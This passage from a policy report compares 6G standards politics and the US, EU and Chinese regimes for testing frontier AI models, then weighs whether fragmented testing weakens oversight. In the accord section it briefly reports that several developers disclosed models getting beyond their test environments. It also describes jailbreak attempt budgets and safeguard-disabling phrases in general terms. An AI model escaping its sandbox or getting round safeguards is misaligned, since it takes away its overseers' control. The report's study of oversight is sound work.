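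Neither the Call to Action nor Trump's memorandum proposes a rival to 3GPP. The governments that signed the Call to Action promised to avoid duplicating the work of industry bodies, and listed promoting "global 6G standards" among their possible next steps. Trump's memorandum likewise calls for advancing American interests inside international standards bodies. A pessimist could still see the two groups as the start of a bloc, because China belongs to neither and both formed while the specifications were still open. IEEE ComSoc also warns that the Call to Action could add complexity or politics to the standards process if governments do not define its scope carefully.

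Frequencies are a more practical problem. Trump's memorandum directs officials to prepare the band from 7.125 to 7.4 gigahertz for commercial use. China's 6G trials use the band just below it, from 6.425 to 7.125 gigahertz, according to ABI Research's *China Approves 6 GHz Trial Spectrum for 6G Development*. The United States can't easily follow, because it opened that band to Wi-Fi in 2020. Different bands make phones more expensive, since each may need its own filters and amplifiers, but they don't require different specifications. 5G phones already support dozens of bands under one standard, and a traveller's phone uses whichever ones are available.

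There is also disagreement about AI. *AI architecture remains unsettled as 6G core timeline compresses* (Tomás, 2026) reports that 3GPP is weighing three designs for the core network. Engineers could build AI into the existing network functions, put it in a separate domain, or organise more of the network around AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves. *6G standards face fragmentation risk amid spectrum and AI disputes, Téral says* (Tomás, 2026) reports that the research firm Téral warns these arguments could fragment the standard. Téral still expects 6G to evolve from existing technology.

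Dean Bubley, a telecoms analyst, put the chance of several technical approaches to 6G at 40% in December 2024. *6G split talk underlines risky work of standards-setting* (Schindler, 2024) describes what might follow, such as one standard in rich countries and another in emerging markets, or a long delay in which operators stay with 4G and 5G. Bubley's figure covers more than a split between America and China. It also includes the possibilities that cost-conscious operators might prefer a modest upgrade of 5G and that a body such as the IEEE could produce a rival technology. Schindler, who works for a patent-licensing firm, called the idea "still fringe opinion" in the industry. The forecast predates the choices that 3GPP made in 2026.

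### Why companies and Beijing want one standard

Designing a modem chip costs about the same whether a company sells ten million or a billion of them. China buys a little under a quarter of the world's smartphones, so a manufacturer that had to make a separate Chinese model would spread the design costs of each model over fewer phones. Chinese companies would suffer too, because Xiaomi, Oppo and Transsion sell huge numbers of phones in India, Africa and Latin America and would have to guess which standard each country would choose. India, Vietnam, Malaysia and Mexico are absent from the Call to Action, as IEEE ComSoc notes, so it would be hard to divide countries into two clear blocs.

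Roaming adds to the pressure for a single standard. A traveller's phone works abroad because the foreign base station uses the same signals and the foreign network can confirm the account with the home network. With two standards, phones would need to support both, as "world phones" did in the years of GSM and CDMA, or travellers would lose their connection. Operators would lose revenue without gaining customers in return.

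The two sides also depend on each other's patents. Companies that take part in 3GPP declare which of their patents a manufacturer would need to use to follow the standard, and promise to license them on fair terms. Huawei therefore collects royalties from Western phone makers, and Qualcomm collects them from Chinese ones. If each bloc wrote its own standard, it would probably still need methods patented by the other side's companies, but those companies would not have promised to license them for that use. Schindler raises this problem but does not find an answer.

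*The 6G pilot* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state weekly Beijing Review, credits China with 40.3% of about 38,000 patent applications related to 6G by mid-2025. The count shows how much Chinese companies have invested, but not how much they will earn, because 3GPP had not yet chosen the technology and nobody could know which patents a 6G phone would need.

Cooperation in the working groups has also survived the sanctions. A November 2025 document list from 3GPP (2025) includes a correction to the 5G specifications that NEC, Huawei, Ericsson, Nokia, Google, ZTE, Samsung and the Chinese research company CATT jointly signed, and the group agreed to it. Routine corrections like this are weak evidence about 6G, where more money is at stake, but they show that engineers from Huawei and Google can still sign the same text.

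Beijing has supported a common standard for years. Shanghai Municipal Government's *China speeds up development of 6G technology* (2023) quotes Zhang Yunming, a vice minister at the ministry that oversees telecoms, on the need for "globally unified 6G standards". He used similar words in November 2024. Xinhua's *China advances innovative development of 6G* (2025) reports that a year later he spoke more loosely of global cooperation on standards and frequencies, and said China had invited foreign companies to join its 6G trials.

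Officials can easily say such things, so China's conduct is a better guide. *Nation OKs real-world 6G trials* (Ma, 2026) reports that the trials China approved in May 2026 follow the ITU's scenarios and performance indicators. In November the ministry approved a pilot programme in eight provinces and municipalities, which the Beijing Review commentary presents as a way to bring better evidence to the international negotiations. The commentary adds that no single country's proposal is likely to prevail. China seems to want as much of its own technology as possible in a worldwide standard, and that technology would be worth far less to it if the rest of the world used a different standard. Its experience with TD-SCDMA gives it another reason to stay with a shared standard.

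### What 3GPP decided in 2026

By the end of the Singapore meeting, 3GPP had made many of the choices on which two camps could most easily have disagreed. Transmissions to the phone will use a form of OFDM, which divides data among many narrow frequencies, as 4G and 5G do. Transmissions from the phone will use two related methods, one of which has a longer range. 6G will divide the signal into timed frames much as 5G does. Ericsson also reports that 6G will largely reuse 5G's channel codes, so the bargain of 2016 will probably last for another generation. Montojo (2026), Qualcomm's head of technical standards, writes in *Building the 6G standard* that 5G technology is already the established foundation of the 6G radio link. Ericsson and Qualcomm both profit from continuity, but they are describing decisions that Chinese companies also accepted.

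These choices make a split in specifications harder. A breakaway group would have to design a different radio link or copy 3GPP's, in which case it would gain little by leaving. It would also have to move quickly, since chip makers will soon start investing in the agreed design.

3GPP delegates have not agreed on whether operators need more than one way to move from 5G to 6G. Many early 5G phones connected through the 4G core network and used 5G only to carry extra data, which delayed features that needed a 5G core. To avoid repeating this, 3GPP designed 6G to work by itself from the start, with base stations that share a frequency between 5G and 6G phones as demand changes. NGMN, an association led by mobile operators, wants frequency sharing to be the main route and argues that anyone who proposes another should have to show that it meets a need sharing cannot.

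Younsun Kim of Samsung, who chairs the radio plenary, said in Singapore that "no decisions were possible" on the matter. The September meeting did not settle it either. Muñoz (2026), in *El 6G se atasca por la falta de acuerdo*, reports that European manufacturers and Huawei disagreed and that 3GPP postponed the choice to its December plenary, which opens in Boston on 7 December according to 3GPP's calendar. The launch is still expected around 2030.

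Huawei and European companies are arguing about which options one specification should contain, not about whether to have two standards. If neither side gives way, 3GPP can include more than one option, as it included two kinds of code in 2016. That compromise would burden operators, since each extra option can mean more combinations of equipment to test and more years of running them side by side, according to TeleSemana. Some regions might also choose different options. Their phones would still share the same basic radio link, although some features might not work everywhere.

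The core network leaves more room for a real difference. 3GPP has not chosen among the three designs for AI there, and the ITU will probably not examine the result. China could add its own AI functions to its core networks, and a foreign phone might never use them. But the core must still exchange standard messages with foreign networks to admit their customers, which limits how much it can differ. Such a partial split is possible by the early 2030s, but it would be much smaller than the one between GSM and CDMA.

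The evidence that suppliers will remain split is much stronger. An official at the American telecoms agency told Semafor that the coalition aims to build market scale for vendors from the democratic world. Nokia, Ericsson and Samsung can gain that scale only if 6G equipment works with everyone's phones, so the American strategy depends on a common specification. Chris Boyer of AT&T called 6G standards "by definition international" at an event about the Call to Action, according to Fierce Network's *US calls on allies to rally around 6G*. Assurance could also divide further if the EU keeps its plan to deny security certificates to high-risk suppliers.

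Governments could still damage the common standard by making it harder for rivals to work on it together. American export rules nearly did so after 2019, and the EU's draft would in effect keep some Chinese suppliers out of European cybersecurity standards work. Companies join 3GPP through one of seven regional bodies, so a Chinese firm that lost its place in Europe could still take part through the Chinese body. It would be more serious if Washington again forbade American engineers to share technical ideas with Huawei, because the Chinese body could not exempt those engineers from American law.

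A serious attempt at a second standard should become visible between February 2027 and February 2029, when the ITU accepts candidates. A separate national submission would be weak evidence of a split, because China and South Korea made their own submissions for 5G but based them on 3GPP's technology. India went further with a modified version called 5Gi, which the ITU approved in 2021. Indian operators objected that it would make phones and equipment more expensive, and its backers soon agreed to merge it into 3GPP's specifications. A Chinese or American candidate with a different radio link and operators ready to buy it would be much stronger evidence. No government had announced one by early December 2026.

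## How the United States, the EU and China test AI models

American officials decide whether to examine a model mainly by how well it can hack. Requirements under EU law depend on how much computing power went into training the model, and those under Chinese law depend on whether the public will use it. A free chatbot built on a small model therefore needs official clearance in China, but would not interest American testers and would face only light duties in Europe.

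### American testing before release

The US federal government has two ways to test a model before its public release. The older one runs through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, and that CAISI later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities. CAISI added agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. These new agreements cover testing before and after release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). The companies may hand over versions with reduced safeguards or none. CAISI focuses on national security risks, chiefly hacking and biological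 and chemical weapons.

President Trump created the newer testing route on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). This route covers only hacking. Officials must develop classified tests of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the intelligence agency that breaks foreign codes and protects military networks, decides which models qualify.

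A developer can ask the government whether its unfinished model is covered. If it is, the developer may give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, whom the company and the government choose together. These partners get the model early so that they can find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. The public may wait longer than 30 days. The Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency lead the work. The order requires them only to consult NIST, CAISI's parent, and does not mention CAISI.

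The order gave officials 60 days to work out the details. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the voluntary framework was final but would not describe it, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). Constantin (2026) explains in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the tests and thresholds are classified, while the framework itself is unpublished but not classified. On 4 August OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others discussed the framework at the White House and agreed to it.

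Outsiders know the framework's contents only through leaks. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a risk to national security, although a person familiar with the briefing said officials had defined neither condition. Companies should submit a version as close to launch as possible. Officials from several agencies will review it in a high-security environment that logs all access. During the review, the developer's own employees may have only limited use of the model.

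That last restriction could matter because companies often use a new model internally for months before selling it, and rules that apply only at release miss whatever goes wrong in that time. The framework would limit internal use for a month at most, near the end of that period. It also appears to leave out open-weight models, although Nolan notes that Washington worries most about those from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. A voluntary review would probably not have covered them anyway, since Chinese developers have little reason to share an unreleased model with the NSA. American officials can instead download such models after release, as CAISI did with Kimi K3.

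The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to the NSA's double role, arguing that one official both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that no outside expert could catch a mistake. It recommends that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models first. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on developers' money. The government would still make the final decision, but the extra step would take up part of a 30-day window.

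CAISI has become weaker. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, the next one resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now runs it part-time. The administration has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics could influence the centre's findings, while others hope that being closer to the president will bring it more money.

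### How voluntary the American review is

Under Order 14409, the testing provisions cannot be read as authorising compulsory licensing, but critics on the left and right say that the administration has created a licensing system in practice. They point to events in the weeks after Trump signed the order. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reports that the administration first revoked public access to Fable, Anthropic's latest model at the time, because of security fears. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a small number of organisations that the government had vetted. OpenAI added that it did not want this to become the normal procedure.

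The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) therefore calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the system looks more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's policy. The two cases show that a large developer can't count on releasing a model over the government's objection. But both came before officials finished the framework in August, so they are weaker evidence of how it works now. They also fit Axios' description, in *Trump's shadow AI policy*, of an administration that intervenes company by company without clear rules. If that description is right, the next developer can't tell from the order's text what would happen if it declined the review.

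Secrecy makes this hard to settle. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. In mid-October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed basic points that remained unclear, including whether a participating company may still share its model with foreign governments. If not, testers in other countries would have to wait until the model's release.

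The clearest binding duties on American developers come from a state law, California's SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026 and applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. When a large developer releases such a model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The risks include cyberattacks, loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction. The law doesn't require a government test or government permission to release the model.

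### The September accord and the bills in Congress

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. He also signed an order that day telling federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", a change of vocabulary that left the testing rules alone. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the accord's four layers:

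- The company monitors its model's abilities and alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its makers intend, during training and use.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
- An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The accord names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also asks companies to make sure that their models do not accidentally break into other systems, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all disclosed that models had got beyond their test environments. It is much broader than Order 14409. But its auditors check a company's procedures, and a company with excellent procedures could still produce a dangerous model, just as a factory with good quality control can make a badly designed product. The companies also choose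 their own auditors, and no accreditation body approves them.

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House's AI industry accord. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not. The accord creates no legal duty, but Trump called it morally binding. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them.

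The Super Intelligence Force, a task force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, follows up on the accord. At its first meeting, in October, it commissioned a study of cyber, biological and model-control risks and assigned one of its vice-chairs to set up incident reporting, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026) in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that it also told companies to report incidents.

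In early December the White House published deadlines for the companies' pledges. The companies are to form the internal teams, hire auditors and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

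Congress could replace all this with law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three proposals, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ most on who would test:

| Proposal | Who would test | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators working inside the companies | The model must meet government safety standards, even for internal use, and the commerce secretary could block it |
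| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The developer would need approval |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards, but the government could block a dangerous model |

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of these bills with a Republican backer, and it is still a discussion draft. Most of it would take effect 18 months after passage, apart from emergency powers to halt a model. Sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill that Congress does not pass before the current session ends in early January 2027. Democrats will then control Congress, which improves the chances of a vote, but Trump, who has said that the companies should police themselves, could veto any bill that passes.

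### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies can build into their products. It places the strictest duties on developers of models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching this threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can add smaller models to the category if they are unusually capable or widely used.

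Computing power is a crude measure of a model's danger, because a better training method can produce an equally capable model with less of it. But a company can calculate how much computing power it will use before the model exists, while an American official has to test a model to learn whether it qualifies. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts its model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Open-weight models are exempt from some of the documentation requirements, but not from the duties for models with systemic risk.

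The Act requires developers to evaluate and red-team these models, reduce the risks they find, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. It leaves the method to a Code of Practice, which independent experts finished in July 2025. Under the Code, developers must always examine four risks: cyberattacks, loss of human control, harmful manipulation of people, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

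Under the Code, the developer does most of the testing. It first writes down which results would make a risk unacceptable. It then tests the model, drawing out its capabilities as well as a skilled misuser could. The Code suggests that testers will usually need at least 20 working days. The developer must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the new model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched properly and found no qualified evaluator. Finally, it sends a report on the risks, tests and safeguards to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

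The report is due by the day the model goes on sale. A developer acting in good faith can send an interim version and deliver the full one up to 15 working days later. Companies do not need the AI Office's approval, so they can release a model while officials are still reading the report. Developers must update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They must also report the worst incidents, such as serious disruption of critical infrastructure, within two days.

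Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral signed in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused the whole Code. The first list of signatories included no Chinese developer.

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and carry out its own evaluation of a model, through the ordinary interface or with deeper access such as source code. It may evaluate a model when the documents are not enough to show whether the company has complied, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It can order a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall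 a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models on the market before August 2025, companies have until August 2027 to comply.

These legal powers are much stronger than those of any American tester, but the EU started with less testing experience than CAISI or the British institute. In 2025 the AI Office invited bids for contracts worth about €9 million to build evaluations for the Code's main risks and help it monitor those risks. It will therefore rely partly on contractors' expertise to check companies' results.

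The EU publishes little about safety results. Developers send their reports to the AI Office in confidence, and the Code requires a public summary only where one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. The Act does require developers to publish a summary of their training data, and the Commission to keep a public list of models with systemic risk.

Much of the news about delays to the AI Act concerns another part of it, the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, are writing standards for these systems that cover risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The Commission originally wanted the standards by April 2025. The work ran so late that in October 2025 the two bodies agreed to let some drafts skip the final vote, hoping to finish around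 the end of 2026.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone the high-risk duties because companies could not follow standards that did not exist. Parliament and the national governments backed new dates of December 2027 for most of these systems and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. The postponement does not affect the duties for general-purpose models. Those duties have no European standard yet, so signatories can use the Code to demonstrate compliance. The Code does not carry the legal presumption of conformity that a finished standard would.

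### China

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, regulate companies that offer AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. They exclude research and internal use. They don't mention computing power, so a basic chatbot can face the same procedure as the country's most capable model.

China requires a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which regulators take to include most public chatbots. A company that offers its own model goes through the full filing, while one that builds an app on somebody else's filed model usually needs only a simpler registration. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, had accepted 302 full filings by the end of 2024 and more than 600 by the end of 2025.

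TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, set out the tests in February 2024 in *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*. It lists 31 risks in five groups. The first covers political and social offences, such as urging people to overthrow the state, promoting separatism or spreading violence and pornography. The others are discrimination, commercial wrongdoing such as stealing trade secrets, violations of personal rights such as privacy, and answers too inaccurate for sensitive uses such as medicine.

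To test for these, the company builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions and puts at least 1,000 of them to the model. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. It also keeps two smaller banks of at least 500 questions each. One contains questions that ask for something plainly forbidden, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. The other contains legitimate questions about subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of them. Without the 5% limit, a company could pass by making its model refuse to discuss politics at all.

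The assessment also covers the training data, and neither American route requires a comparable check. The company samples each source before using it and must reject any in which more than 5% of the material is illegal or harmful. Human reviewers then check at least 4,000 items from the whole collection, and at least 96% of them must be acceptable.

The company can do the assessment itself or hire someone else to do it. It sends the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, which reviews them, can run its own tests on the service and passes the case to the national office. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2024 that officials were testing companies' models with batches of questions, many about politically sensitive subjects and President Xi Jinping. An employee at one company said that officials failed its model without a clear explanation and that passing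 took months of adjustments.

All this happens before the public launch. After it, providers must stop illegal output when they find it and correct the model. Officials can inspect the service, ask how the company chose and labelled its data, suspend a service that breaks the rules, and have foreign services blocked. The Measures are binding, while the TC260 requirements, which became the national standard GB/T 45654 in November 2025, are only recommended, as the "T" indicates. But the CAC uses these requirements to judge filings, so a company that wants to launch can't safely ignore them. The CAC publishes the names of services that have passed, but not their scores.

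China's amended Cybersecurity Law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, contains the country's first provision on AI in a law of that rank. The provision commits the state to improving ethical rules, risk monitoring, risk assessment and safety supervision. It gives regulators a firmer basis for writing new rules but contains no test for dangerous abilities.

Chinese officials do discuss such abilities in version 2.0 of the *AI Safety Governance Framework*, published in September 2025. It covers automated cyberattacks, loss of human control, and AI help with nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. It recommends countermeasures and proposes grading risks by severity, but companies face no penalty for ignoring this guidance. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Huawei, signed voluntary commitments through an industry alliance to set up safety teams,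 red-team their models and be more open about their safety measures.

State-backed institutes do most of the public testing for these dangers. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a framework for managing frontier risks, and the laboratory tested Chinese and foreign models against it. Most models reached the framework's warning zone for persuading and manipulating people, but none crossed its red lines for any risk. Those results predate the much stronger models of 2026. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under the industry ministry, also runs safety benchmarks. A developer doesn't need a good result from either institute to complete the filing process for its service.

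### One model on release day

A hypothetical company has finished a closed model that is better at hacking than any on the market, and plans to release it in the United States, the EU and China on 1 March 2027. The company is hypothetical because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't offer their models in mainland China, so a real American model wouldn't normally be tested there.

The company notifies the European Commission first, within two weeks of its training run passing 10²⁵ operations in the autumn of 2026. The Commission learns that a large model is coming but not what it can do. In November the company files in China, submitting its question banks, scores and data samples. Provincial officials test the service with their own questions, ask for changes and approve it in February.

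In early January the company asks American officials whether the model is covered. The NSA runs its classified tests and confirms that it is. On 16 January the company gives officials access to a nearly finished version, and 30 days later it gives the model to a few banks and power companies. On 1 March it opens the service to everyone, sends its risk report to the AI Office and publishes the summary that California requires.

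| On 1 March, what would officials know about... | United States | EU | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking ability | Results of their own classified tests | The company's results, in a report that has just arrived | Nothing from the required tests |
| Help with biological or chemical weapons | CAISI's results, if the company has an agreement and CAISI tested for this | The company's results | Perhaps whether the service refuses some dangerous requests, but not what the model could do |
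| Escape from human control | Possibly the company's own findings | The company's results | Nothing from the required tests |
| Political and other forbidden content | Nothing from the required tests | Only what bears on harmful manipulation | The company's scores and their own test results |
| Training data | Nothing, unless the company volunteers it | A public summary, with more on request | Sources and sampling results |
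| Their power to stop the release | Pressure, but no licensing law | Restriction or withdrawal afterwards | Refusal of the filing |

The Americans know most about the model's most alarming ability but have no licensing law that would let them block a release the company insists on. The Europeans could force the model off the market, but on 1 March they would have to act on a report that nobody has had time to check. The Chinese could have stopped the launch in advance, but their tests would have given them no reason to, because a model that declines sensitive questions can pass however skilled it is at hacking.

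A less cooperative company would change the American column most. If it declined the review and had no agreement with CAISI, the US government might know little more than the public does. The European column also depends on the company's honesty, because a company that illegally hides a bad result risks a fine only if the AI Office later finds out.

### Overlaps and differences

The American accord, the EU's Code and China's governance framework all mention cyberattacks, biological or chemical weapons, and models that escape their makers' control. Only the EU legally requires developers to assess all of these risks. The American government tests for some of them when companies agree, and China relies on guidance, voluntary promises and research institutes. China's most thorough compulsory testing is for political content, which the American and European tests barely cover.

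All three also rely on the developer for access and much of the evidence, and more than one government could use some of that evidence. A company that has run a careful hacking evaluation for its European report can give the same results to CAISI or summarise them for California. Little of the American government's own testing could be reused in Europe. Order 14409 lets officials share their assessments with developers where appropriate, but a company would need American permission to include a classified result in a report to Brussels. China's scores would be of little use to the United States or the EU because they come from testing a service with its filters on.

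The regimes differ most on open-weight models and on timing. A very large open-weight model is subject to the full systemic-risk duties in the EU but appears to fall outside the American framework. China requires a company to file before it offers the public a chatbot based on one, but the Measures don't clearly require a developer to file if it only posts the model's parameters online. American and Chinese officials can examine a model before its release, whereas the EU's AI Office may first receive results on the day of release.

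Outsiders would learn much less than any of the three governments. ABC News reports that in August 2026 Congress began asking why CAISI had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. Without those reports, a researcher checking on 1 March how dangerous the invented company's model was would find only a name on a Chinese list, an entry on a European list and the company's own summary for California.

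## The case that a split in AI testing would weaken oversight

Before any government had an AI safety institute, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) asked in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* whether separate bodies could govern AI or whether the world needed a central organisation. They studied other international regimes and found that centralising had both advantages and disadvantages.

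Later writers have given more specific reasons to worry about fragmentation. *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis et al., 2024) points to harm that crosses borders, companies that seek out weak rules, and unequal expertise among governments. Bengio and colleagues give the same reasons and add that incompatible national standards can make safety measures less effective.

People who accept these reasons disagree about the remedy. Faveri and colleagues, who study AI interoperability, want countries to make their rules overlap, for example by referring to the same standards. They think imposing uniform rules from above could backfire. Belfield (2024) goes much further in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* and proposes an international AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The new agency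 would harmonise national regimes and monitor compliance, and countries without a certified regime could not import the most advanced chips.

Their reasons all support the prediction that if the United States, the EU and China test models separately and reject each other's results, a dangerous model is more likely to reach the public unnoticed. This could happen in several ways, each of which depends on assumptions that may be false.

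### Results that nobody can compare

Testers who work separately choose different methods. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how AI evaluations fail, reports that organisations use different protocols, attempt budgets and judges, which makes models hard to compare. The attempt budget is the number of tries a tester gets at each forbidden request. If each try has an independent 1% chance of getting past a model's safeguards, a laboratory that allows 10 tries will succeed with about 10% of its requests, while one that allows 500 tries on the same model will succeed with about 99%.

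Such differences matter because officials usually want to know whether a new model is more dangerous than those already on sale. Lee and colleagues warn that when evidence is scattered, nobody can compare a model's safety with the industry's normal level. *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator* (2026) says that differences in testing tools and report formats in Europe make it harder for regulators to build up knowledge.

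A geopolitical split would be to blame for incomparable results only if the governments' methods would otherwise converge. Two American companies can already produce incomparable results without any rivalry between governments. For the split to weaken oversight, the differences must also be hidden or too complicated to correct. If both laboratories in the example published their attempt budgets, a statistician could largely reconcile the results.

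*Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026), a paper on how companies control the accounts and permissions of AI agents, calls the European, American and Chinese frameworks "fundamentally incompatible". But a legal conflict over those controls need not stop two laboratories from running the same hacking test.

### Models that no competent tester examines

A model could escape all three regimes if it cannot hack, took little computing power to train and is not offered to the public. A company might train a small biology model and offer it only to research laboratories. If governments compared their lists, they could notice the gap and ask somebody to test the model. Otherwise, each government might assume that another had tested it.

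Belfield's agency is meant to prevent a more alarming version of this, in which a company trains a very powerful model without any government knowing. The plan relies on such training needing huge data centres that are hard to hide. Belfield acknowledges that the case for the agency would be much weaker if developers could train such models with far less computing power.

After a split, countries without good testers might receive conflicting American and Chinese reports and have nobody qualified to judge between them. In the World Internet Conference's assessment of 24 countries, fewer than 40% had relatively stable arrangements for red-teaming and for testing whole AI systems. The rest must rely largely on companies or foreign governments.

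A split would make coverage worse only if cooperation could fill gaps that separate regimes would leave, and if countries without testers were willing to use foreign results when they could get them.

### Developers that look for the weakest rules

United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* compares AI developers to merchants who avoided a king's tax by docking a few miles along the coast. *AI regulation*, an article by Lancieri, explains that when a government regulates, companies either comply or look for a way around the rules. The government can then tolerate some evasion or extend its rules across borders. A split would make extending them harder, because a government usually needs help from foreign authorities to enforce its rules abroad.

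*Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) raises the same worry within the EU. A regulatory sandbox is a programme in which a company tries out a product under official supervision. The paper warns that companies may pick whichever country's sandbox is easiest to get through, even though every member state applies the same Act. If this is a risk among countries that share a law and a court, it should be greater among rivals that share neither.

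A developer will avoid a test only if it gains more than it loses by doing so. A developer that moved its laboratory abroad would still have to give up its European customers, or delay selling to them, to escape the EU's rules.

Companies also use the threat of arbitrage to argue for weaker rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports that OpenAI warned that development could move to countries with minimal oversight and argued that even modest requirements could undermine American national security. The paper criticises this reasoning as part of a wider belief that countries must sacrifice safety rules to stay competitive. Supporters of cooperation can agree that companies might move, but would respond by strengthening the weakest rules.

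### Repeated tests and missing warnings

The members of the International Network have limited money, staff and time, and have not agreed on what evaluators should test first, according to the AI Security Institute. Suppose two governments can each run 12 thorough tests a year, and every test covers one model and one risk. If they accept each other's results, they can cover 24 combinations of model and risk. Otherwise, both will probably start with the best-known models, and together they may cover few more than 12.

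This arithmetic assumes that skilled testers are the main bottleneck and that a second test adds nothing. But a second test can expose a mistake in the first, so the real loss would be smaller than 12 tests. That loss could still leave important risks unexamined.

Governments can share warnings much more easily than staff. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) observe in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that one country can use safety knowledge without leaving less for others. If a laboratory in Singapore finds a phrase that disables a popular model's safeguards, every other government that hears about it can benefit.

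The World Internet Conference's writing group found that only about a quarter of 24 countries had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses, and fewer than 30% had them for sharing risk information and holding exercises across borders. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) suggests learning from the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, which require governments to report outbreaks that could become international emergencies. *Physical AI* (2026), which deals with AI in robots and other machines, proposes common categories for incidents and safety notices that cross borders. Countries could adopt both without having the same laws.

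However, a government can reject another's certificates and still act on its warnings. An American official who would never accept a Chinese laboratory's assurance that a model is safe could still read its report of a new attack and test the attack. Warnings would stop only if the governments broke off contact or kept their findings secret. They might well keep them secret, since a detailed warning about biological weapons or hacking could help someone cause the harm. Blomquist and colleagues add that countries may keep safety tools private to protect a technological lead.

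### Findings that rivals dismiss as propaganda

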